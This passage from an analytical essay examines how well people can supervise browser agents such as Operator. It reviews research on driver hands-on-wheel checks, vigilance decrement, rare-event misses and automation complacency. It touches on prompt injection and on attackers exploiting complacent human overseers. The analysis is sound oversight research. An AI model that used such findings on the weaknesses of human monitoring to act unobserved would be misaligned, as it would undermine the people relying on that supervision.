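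Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of silent reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. The drivers had learned to answer before the tones began. Around the silent reminders, they also spent more time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9 points) and doing other activities (up 9 points). They took their hands off again about a second sooner once a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues describe these drivers as having found "windows of opportunity" for doing other things.

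The torque sensor also often failed to detect hands that were on the wheel. In 52% of the silent reminders where the video showed the hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not turning it enough. Drivers usually stopped a reminder by nudging the wheel, but 126 times they used a knee or another part of the body. Silent reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% of the time during it.

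The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. It shows how the drivers learned to respond to the reminders, but it can't show whether they paid less attention over whole trips, because the researchers analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one.

For the other study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, gave 29 people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Its torque sensor issued a warning if the hands were off the wheel for too long. Volvo updated the software twice while the study was running, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups: before the updates (A), between them (B) and after both (C). They then measured how much of the time on highways the drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that took their hands and eyes:

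| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Yet group B's drivers kept contact with the wheel almost 100% of the time throughout, and group C's took both hands off for 2% of the time or less, so drivers in both groups would almost always have passed a hands-on-wheel check.

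The trend in groups A and B rests on very little driving, as they used Pilot Assist for only 1.0 and 0.6 hours in total in the second fortnight. Group C's figures are more reliable, with 26 hours of use. But the researchers recruited that group for its highway mileage and put more emphasis on the system's benefits when training it, so its higher distraction may have nothing to do with the software. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan declined to attribute the differences between the groups to the updates.

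### Eyes on the obstacle

One response to these studies is to check drivers' eyes as well as their hands. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), all from Volvo Cars, tested drivers who had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom faced an obstacle that the automation would not avoid.

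*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up for those 76 drivers. Each supervised the car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising the car and would have to deal with, among other things, objects in the lane. If a driver looked away for too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and were warned if they took them off for five seconds.

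Then the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and uncovered a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag, about three seconds away. The test car neither braked nor warned the driver. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, though all but one had their eyes on the road continuously for the last two seconds. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from the rule, but the drivers who had to hold the wheel also started steering no earlier than the others.

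The drivers who crashed differed from the others in what they expected of the car. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite having been told otherwise. All 21 had high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. The researchers asked about trust after the event, so hitting or missing the object may have influenced the answers. A test track with an inflatable car is also less frightening than a highway. The crash rate depends on the scenario. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, two of 22 drivers collided with an obstacle when the automation failed at the end of their last drive.

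Explaining the system's limits beforehand was not enough to correct the expectation. Sixty of the 76 drivers had received detailed classroom training on those limits, and at least 12 of those 60 crashed. This gives reason to doubt that the Dutch quiz will work, although the experiment had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented some crashes.

Users of a browser agent can form the same kind of expectation. Operator usually asked for confirmation before important actions, but not always. A user who sees the wrong name in an email's address line may reasonably wait to fix it when Operator asks for confirmation. If Operator doesn't ask, the email goes out with the mistake even though the user was present and paying attention.

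### What presence checks can do

Presence checks are still useful, most simply because a user who has walked away can't stop the agent. If the agent pauses whenever the user leaves, it does no harm while they are gone. This doesn't depend on the user's vigilance, because the check only has to detect their absence.

Reminders also shorten lapses. In Mueller and colleagues' study, escalated reminders became rarer, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Other research has found that drivers are more likely to crash the longer they look away from the road, so replacing long lapses with short ones is probably an improvement. IIHS cautions that the effect on safety is hard to measure, and that at some point short lapses become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little.

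Some evidence suggests that a hands-on-wheel rule can help people intervene. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, who imposed the rule only on drivers who had ignored reminders to look at the road. Those drivers were more successful at correcting the car when it silently drifted out of its lane. A hand on the wheel may matter more for a sideways drift, where the driver can feel the car turning, than for an object straight ahead.

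A presence check may be more informative as a record of attention over time than as a condition for letting the agent continue. In the Volvo experiments, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, and slow reactions to the reminders were another sign of risk. A designer could use a similar history to supervise a particular user more closely, for instance by asking for more confirmations. But this would miss some people, because a gaze fixed unusually firmly on the centre of the road was also a sign of risk, and a camera that only checks whether the eyes are on the road would count that driver as attentive.

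Designers of browser agents also have an advantage over carmakers, because an agent can usually pause between two clicks without harm. A car can't simply stop in a live lane when its driver looks away, so it warns first and escalates over many seconds, and drivers learn to use those seconds to keep looking away. Watch mode could therefore be much stricter than any car, with no grace period. But it would also pause more often for people who are watching, and users who have to wiggle the mouse every few seconds to keep the agent going may learn, as the Tesla drivers did, to satisfy the check without paying attention.

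## Vigilance decrement and the missing of rare events

A user who passes every presence check still has to stay attentive until something goes wrong, which may take weeks with a good agent. Psychologists call sustained attention while watching for infrequent events vigilance. Two failures of vigilance matter for watch mode. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection, or a slowing of response, as a watch goes on. The prevalence effect is a tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even during a short watch.

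### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

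In the experiments Mackworth published in 1948, participants watched a plain white dial that stood in for the radar screen. Its six-inch pointer moved the same distance every second, but occasionally it skipped a step, which they had to report. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. On either count, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were skips.

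Some participants watched for one hour and others for two. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried two ways of alerting people during a two-hour watch. In one, participants waited for instructions by telephone, and after an hour a single message encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told participants to be on high alert then and to expect more skips. This had no effect. Operator's watch-mode warning, which told users that a site handled sensitive data, was more like the danger-zone alert than the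 telephone call, though the comparison is loose because Mackworth's danger was imaginary and the risk to a user's mailbox is real.

Other laboratories found the same pattern, but the size of the drop varied. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three of them. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

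Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss in detection was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The loss was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. None of the studies met his original criteria, so he had to relax them to have anything to analyse. He also complained that researchers averaged detection over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the fall. Later work by Teichner, cited by the National Academies, found that at least half of the loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

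### What makes the decrement larger

The event rate is the number of things per minute that an observer has to check, whether or not anything is wrong. For someone watching a browser agent, each click or typed entry is an event. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that the event rate matters most in combination with the load on memory.

*The vigilance decrement* describes one of his experiments, in which people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. About one sound in 15 was a target at either speed. In one version, every sound was a burst of noise and the target had a tone inside it, which made no demand on memory. In the other, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to remember how loud the normal tone was.

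Hits and false alarms both fell over time in all four combinations, which means listeners became more reluctant to report a target. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other sounds, fell only when the task relied on memory and the sounds came fast. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only in the version that relied on memory.

See and colleagues (1995) questioned whether the loss was that limited. They analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in most of them. The average was about 0.7 on a standardised scale, a fairly large effect. Event rate still mattered, but how much depended on the kind of task.

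Weak and brief signals are also harder to detect in a long watch, and people detect more signals when they last longer, up to about four seconds. People do worse when they cannot predict when or where a signal will appear, and they concentrate on the places where signals are most common. Results for complex displays conflict. One experimenter had people watch three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal. Others used up to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though people still missed signals. A report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a similar conflict. In one experiment, people monitoring 6 or 36 symbols rarely missed a critical one and slowed by only about a second over three hours, but other researchers found losses large enough to matter in practice.

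A browser agent that acts every four seconds produces 15 events a minute, which was Parasuraman's slow rate and so favours the user. But the task also loads the user's memory, because the user has to compare each action with a request that may have scrolled off the screen, and with facts the request never mentioned, such as which of two Annas is the accountant. The signal can also be brief. If the agent fills in the wrong address and clicks "Send" two seconds later, the user has two seconds to see the mistake. A user who has learned that mistakes tend to appear in the text of a reply may rarely look at the address line.

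### Why detection falls

One explanation is that watching is hard work. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), reviewed behavioural, neural and self-report studies and rejected the old view that monitoring is undemanding and that people do it badly because they are under-stimulated. People report less engagement and more distress after a vigilance task than before it, and these changes are greater for harder tasks. Grier and her co-authors (2003) also argued that vigilance is effortful and not mindless. On this view, observers use up mental resources faster than they can replace them, which would explain why Mackworth's participants recovered after a break.

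The rival explanation is that the work is too dull to hold people's attention. Some of the older evidence concerns physiological arousal. *The Watching*, Gawron's 2019 review of vigilance research, notes that poor detection goes with low arousal and that caffeine, nicotine and loud noise all reduce the decrement. More recent versions of the explanation concern mind-wandering. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that a person's mental capacity stays the same during a watch but more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts, through poor control or by choice. Other researchers add that the choice can be sensible, since a person who expects nothing to happen gains more from thinking about something else.

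The benefit of breaks fits both accounts, because a break gives a tired person rest and a bored person a change. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment is harder to explain with the resource account, because people's detection jumped even though the call gave them no rest. The reports of strain are harder to explain with the boredom account, although forcing oneself to concentrate on something dull may well be tiring. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the data and that several causes often operate together.

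Researchers also dispute whether the drop in detection reflects a loss of ability. Observers may instead adopt a stricter response criterion, meaning that they want more evidence before reporting a problem. There is good reason to expect this, because researchers often give participants practice with frequent signals. Participants then begin the real task expecting too many, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. In 1978 Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this idea. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" theory, in which observers who miss signals come to believe that signals are even rarer, become more reluctant to report them and so miss more.

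Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many reported losses of sensitivity were shifts in the criterion. When observers become more reluctant to report a signal, their hits and false alarms should both fall. But in most modern vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall. If an observer's hit rate drops from 90% to 70% while recorded false alarms stay at or near zero, the calculated d′ falls even if the observer has only become more cautious.

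They tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in lures, words for creatures without four legs, which prompted false alarms. When they counted all responses, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the stricter criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that Thomson and his co-authors had misinterpreted earlier research and relied on that misinterpretation in their own study. Hancock and Szalma, two of these critics, later ran the animal task with 130 people. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), they report that they replicated the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures of sensitivity. So the finding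 seems solid, at least for that task, but it is less clear whether it applies to the many older studies with harder tasks.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) looked for a third cause, the attention lapse, in which a person briefly stops processing the task. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because during a lapse a person misses even an obvious signal. They compared the beginning and end of a watch by 99 young adults and found all three changes.

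A larger experiment of the same kind cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged the distance between pairs of small marks in visual noise, 40 times a minute, under conditions meant to reduce sensitivity. The analysis found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer guesses of "yes", and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified statistical model.

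All these tasks rely mainly on the senses or on simple categories. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, tested something closer to checking an agent's work. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw a column of four three-digit readings and judged whether their average indicated a normal state or a problem. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses became more common and participants guessed "problem" less often, but their estimates of the average became more precise. These changes partly cancelled out, and the overall effect was modest. But one column in five indicated a problem, so the task does not show how people cope with rare problems.

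Research in 2025 has not settled the dispute. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that near-zero false alarms and lapses can each produce a spurious loss of sensitivity, but considers it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses in every situation. *Beyond detection rate* argues that sensitivity and criterion can't be calculated reliably from the usual tasks, partly because those tasks produce so few false alarms.

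The answer affects what would help the user of a browser agent. Larger type for the recipient's address does little for someone whose mind has wandered. Recent evidence is stronger for such lapses of attention and for reluctance to intervene. An easier way to stop the agent might overcome that reluctance.

### The prevalence effect

When problems are rare, a watcher's criterion for reporting one can become stricter, causing misses from early in a watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people had become used to not finding any.

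An older experiment hints at the mechanism. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. People shown more targets had more hits and more false alarms, as one would expect if they had become readier to say "yes".

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners first searched simulated bags in which at most 5% contained a threat, then a set in which half did, with feedback on their answers, and finally another set with few threats. They detected a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the final set than in the earlier ones with few threats, so a burst of frequent threats with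 feedback seems to help for at least a short time afterward.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in email, where many of a browser agent's risks also arise. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant in that condition saw only three attacks, so the results are more informative about the group than about any one person.

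Sawyer and Hancock conclude from this that when automated defences remove most attacks, the people behind them become more likely to miss the rest. They call this the prevalence paradox. As OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models and filters, users meet fewer successful injections. That is a large gain in safety, but if Sawyer and Hancock are right, it makes each user a weaker defence against the next one. They also suggest that an attacker could deliberately put operators in this state, and so attack the human instead of the software.

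### Catching problems that are one in a hundred

Signal detection theory can show how many errors a rational observer should miss. A user with a d′ of 2, which is fairly good, might watch an agent take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong and 9,900 are sound. With a neutral criterion (c = 0), the user catches 84% of the wrong actions and also stops 16% of the sound ones, for 16 misses and about 1,570 false alarms.

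Now suppose the user wants to make as few errors as possible and treats every error as equally bad. Gawron gives a formula for the best point at which to start reporting problems. Leaving out the value of correct decisions, it is:

β = [P(sound) ÷ P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

β is how many times more likely the evidence must be under "wrong" than under "sound" before the user should stop the agent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. In the standard version of the theory, where both groups of events follow bell curves of the same width, c equals the natural logarithm of β, divided by d′, which is 4.6 ÷ 2, or about 2.3.

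A user with this criterion catches only about 10 of the 100 wrong actions and stops about 5 correct ones. That makes 95 errors, compared with 1,587 for the neutral user. But a user who never looked at the screen would make 100 errors, so by this measure careful watching is hardly better than not watching.

The result changes when a miss costs more than a false alarm, as it usually does:

| Cost of a miss, in needless stops | Best criterion (c) | Wrong actions caught, out of 100 | Sound actions stopped, out of 9,900 |
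|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 44 | 158 |
| 100 | about 0 | 84 | 1,583 |
| 1,000 | −1.16 | 98 | 5,565 |

If a needless stop takes ten seconds, 100 of them take about 17 minutes. Many mistakes with email or money are worse than losing 17 minutes, so a rational user would choose a criterion near the bottom of the table. But at 15 actions a minute, someone who stops 16% of the sound actions interrupts the agent about every 25 seconds, and someone using the criterion in the bottom row interrupts more than half of its actions. At that point, doing the task by hand is probably quicker.

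Greater sensitivity would ease this tradeoff. If wrong actions were much easier to recognise, with a d′ of 4, even the user who treats all errors as equal would catch about 80 of the 100 and stop only about 8 sound actions. The tradeoff gets worse as wrong actions become rarer. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and d′ is 2, a miss has to be about 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop to justify a neutral criterion. If each stop takes ten seconds, a miss would have to be as bad as losing about 28 hours of the user's time.

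One in 10,000 is a plausible assumption. In OpenAI's early test of Operator, the model made five serious errors in 100 tasks. If each task took 20 actions, that would be one serious error in 400 actions, and agents have become more reliable since.

People don't follow the formula exactly. Gawron lists objections to the theory by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who doubted that observers are always rational or can place all the evidence on a single scale. Users also don't know how often their agent goes wrong. The people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of the rarest targets, not 90%, although that task had a different d′. Still, the calculation explains why asking users to try harder may achieve little. Someone who lets nearly everything through may be responding sensibly to what they have seen, and their only mistake may be underestimating the harm a miss would do.

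### Pilots who watch for a living

Most of these experiments used volunteers who sat in front of a dull display with nothing else to do. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied people who monitor as part of their job. They tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. Airlines have one of the two pilots watch the instruments and call out as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. The researchers counted how many of these callouts the pilots made during descents that averaged 16.5 minutes.

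The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one of the 16 missed none. There was no significant decline from the first callout to the third. This doesn't contradict Mackworth, partly because the periods were short and partly because pilots seldom had more than a few minutes of uninterrupted watching. They also had to operate the aircraft's systems and talk to air traffic control and the other pilot.

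Pilots who were free when a callout was due made it 82% of the time (93 of 113), while pilots who were busy with something else made it 42% of the time (11 of 26). The study was observational, so busy moments may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large and every pilot was trained for this job.

When the pilots weren't interrupted, their minds wandered instead. Casner and Schooler asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers were unrelated to the flight. Pilots tended to let their minds wander during natural gaps in the work, where it did little harm, but their minds also wandered when there were no gaps, and then they missed callouts.

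Making a callout is easier than catching a browser agent's wrong action, because the pilot knows the callout is coming and what to say. But a missed callout doesn't always mean a missed altitude, since the pilot may have noticed it and forgotten to announce it. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how often a browser user would miss an error, and the gap between 82% and 42% is more useful. A user with a report open on a second monitor is like the busy pilot, but without the training, and the chance of catching a harmful action depends on what the user is doing when it happens.

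### How long people watch an agent

Mackworth's longest watch lasted two hours, and many browser tasks are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, its agent for programmers, works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures are only a rough guide, because programming is not web browsing and models have improved a lot since January. They suggest that most stretches of uninterrupted agent work end well before the full vigilance decrement has occurred, but that a small and growing number last long enough for it to occur.

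The decrement is therefore a minor concern for short tasks. A user who watches for five minutes, does something else for an hour and then returns has had the kind of break that restored the performance of Mackworth's participants.

The effect of rarity does not reset in the same way. In several studies cited by the National Academies, people trained with frequent signals later detected more of them than people trained with rare ones, even when both groups then faced the same rate. Someone who has used an agent every day for three months may have seen thousands of sound actions and no serious error, and will expect the same from the first minute of the next task. The agent's good record also makes the user trust it more, which is another reason to check less.

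Users of browser agents get little feedback on what they miss. In Mackworth's experiments, telling people how they were doing reduced or removed the vigilance decrement. A user who doesn't notice that the agent chose the wrong recipient may find out days later or never, and until then the error looks like a correct action.

On long tasks, users face both the vigilance decrement and the rarity of errors. If an agent spent ten seconds on each of 300 emails, the job would take 50 minutes. A user who watched all of it would be well past the 35 minutes by which detection had finished declining in Teichner's studies, and would probably have seen no serious error.

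## Automation complacency: why people check a reliable system less

Someone who hands a task to a browser agent usually has other work to do, unlike the volunteers in most vigilance experiments. Automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less well than its risks require, typically occurs when people have other work and the system is usually right.

### Complacency, bias and justified trust

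Suppose a user watches an agent answer the day's mail. If the user follows every click but misses a wrong recipient after 40 minutes, the likely cause is the vigilance decrement, which can occur without any automation.

Another user writes a report while the agent works and glances at the agent twice, although some of its replies are going to important clients. This is complacency, not worn-out attention. The user has directed their attention to the report, which can happen in the first minute.

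A user who pays for a flight that the agent reports as the cheapest, without looking at other fares, is showing automation bias, a tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, such as paying for the wrong flight because the agent recommended it, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the system gave no warning.

A user who glances twice at an agent filing newsletters into a folder may be doing nothing wrong, because mistakes there are rare and easy to undo. The user with the important clients behaves the same way but risks more, so how often someone looks at the screen isn't enough to tell complacency from justified trust.

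### The flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. They had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track by hand and managed its fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice.

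For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the high and low levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the variable group. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so high reliability alone doesn't explain the result. The changes in reliability may have reminded the variable group that the routine could fail.

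When participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were also steering and managing fuel.

Failures were far more common in these sessions than in real equipment, since researchers need enough of them to count. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once. People were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks to do and when it came late in the session. The effect of other tasks is consistent with complacency, and the effect of timing looks like the vigilance decrement, so a user on a long task may suffer from both.

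Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised the automation's reliability to realistic levels. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also did worse on displays that took more thought to check.

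As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that people who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it and used it more often were poorer monitors. But this correlation doesn't show that trust caused the poor monitoring, because someone who rarely checks will notice few failures and so has little reason to lose trust.

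Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They regard complacency and bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central role. Their review gives reason to doubt safeguards that consist of advice, such as Anthropic's request that users of Claude in Chrome stay alert.

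### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were calling people complacent without showing that those people had checked too little. Someone who divides their attention between several tasks will miss some failures even if they divide it as well as possible. To establish complacency, a researcher must work out how often a well-informed person would look at the automated system and then show that participants looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word was unfair. "So-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", they wrote, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations.

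A simple calculation shows why a reliable system deserves less checking. Checking an action is worth the effort if:

p × d × L > k

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this in time, L is the loss if the error goes through, and k is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes five seconds and reveals 80% of errors. If an agent gets one action in 400 wrong, the user should check any action whose failure would lose them more than about 42 minutes. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the threshold rises to about 17 hours. A user who checks most emails with the first agent but only payments with the second is responding correctly to the lower error rate.

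But users don't know p and have to estimate it from experience. If something has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. A user who has seen 3,000 actions without an error can rule out error rates above roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, it would still be worth checking any action whose failure would lose the user more than about 1.7 hours. The 3,000 actions are evidence only if the user would have noticed any errors.

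People often judge something safe after very little experience. Aerossurance's article describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and nothing had happened. After lunch, relying on that one safe walk, they did the same and narrowly escaped a train. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part.

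Prompt injection makes a user's estimate of the agent's error rate even less reliable, because the chance of an error depends on what the agent is reading. A user may have a good idea of how often the agent goes wrong on ordinary pages but no idea how often it does so on pages an attacker has written.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled how often people should ideally check each task in a flight simulation where one of the tasks was automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in ways that incurred higher penalties, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it less so.

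This finding is compatible with Bailey and Scerbo's, even though their participants got worse with experience. Bailey and Scerbo counted detected failures, while Bagheri and Jamieson also counted the effort spent looking, so a person can miss more failures and still be more efficient overall. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the automation's reliability did not change the best strategy, whereas it matters a great deal in the simple calculation above. Whether a person counts as complacent therefore depends heavily on how the researcher models the task.

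Experiments could separate the two explanations by raising the stakes of some actions and keeping everything else the same. People who ration their attention sensibly would check the risky actions more often, and complacent people would not. Researchers could also tell participants the true failure rate. If checking then improved, the participants had been misinformed rather than careless. Some evidence supports this, since later researchers cite another 2004 study by Bagheri and Jamieson for the finding that complacency is more likely when nobody explains the automation's behaviour.

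Research on driving also suggests that people can ration attention well. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) treats drivers' glances away from the road as an adaptation to uncertainty, and cites an earlier model in which drivers vary the length of these glances between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds depending on traffic. But a driver who steers by hand and looks away for too long sees at once that the car has drifted, while a browser agent's user usually gets no such warning because the task looks finished.

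If users check too little because they underestimate the risk, accurate information about the agent's errors should help. If they have correctly judged that most actions are harmless, a watch mode that makes them follow every click wastes their effort, and they will probably look for ways around it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), ten years before the flight-simulator experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the problem lies in the job. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

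She argues that designers consider human operators unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge's next premise is that people are bad at monitoring. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, and concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". This overstates the evidence, since Mackworth's participants still noticed most of the skips after two hours. But her argument only requires that people miss a good share of rare problems, which later research supports.

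An alarm could alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge thought operators would not do this well if the equipment had been working acceptably for a long time, which is an early description of complacency. She added that managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a user can pass a presence check by moving the mouse without watching what the agent is doing.

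The operator may also be unable to recognise a wrong decision. Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and it may weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if a company automated a decision because human judgement was not good enough, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

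Finally, operators who only monitor lose the ability to take over. Their physical skills and knowledge of the plant fade without use, and they lack an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring and suddenly has to step in has had no such preparation, and must deal with an unusual problem that requires more skill than average.

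As automation improves and failures become rarer, the person monitoring it has less reason to look, less practice and less knowledge of the system's current state. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Agents that rarely fail

Much of this applies to browser agents. Watch mode leaves the user to catch what the model and its filters miss. Someone who has delegated their mail for three months may still know how to write an email, but they no longer know what each conversation is about, and they need to know that to notice when a reply is wrong.

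Users of browser agents are better placed than Bainbridge's operators in two ways. A plant's control system may have better information than its operator about the right setting, but users know things about their own wishes that the agent can only infer. A browser agent can also stop, while Bainbridge's difficult cases were processes that have to keep going, such as an aircraft in flight. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended making it automatic.

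Better automation also makes the user safer overall, even if they monitor it less well. If an agent makes 25 serious errors in 10,000 actions and the user catches half of them, 12.5 get through on average. If a better agent makes one serious error in the same number of actions and its complacent user catches only 10% of errors, 0.9 get through. When errors become r times rarer, the user can end up worse off only if they used to catch more than 1 − 1/r of them. For r = 25, that is 96%, which few people could manage.

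Watching prevented 12.5 errors with the first agent but only 0.1 with the second. But the calculation assumes that the user gives both agents the same work. If the better agent's record leads the user to give it access to their bank account as well as their newsletters, the remaining errors will do more damage, and an attacker will have more to gain.

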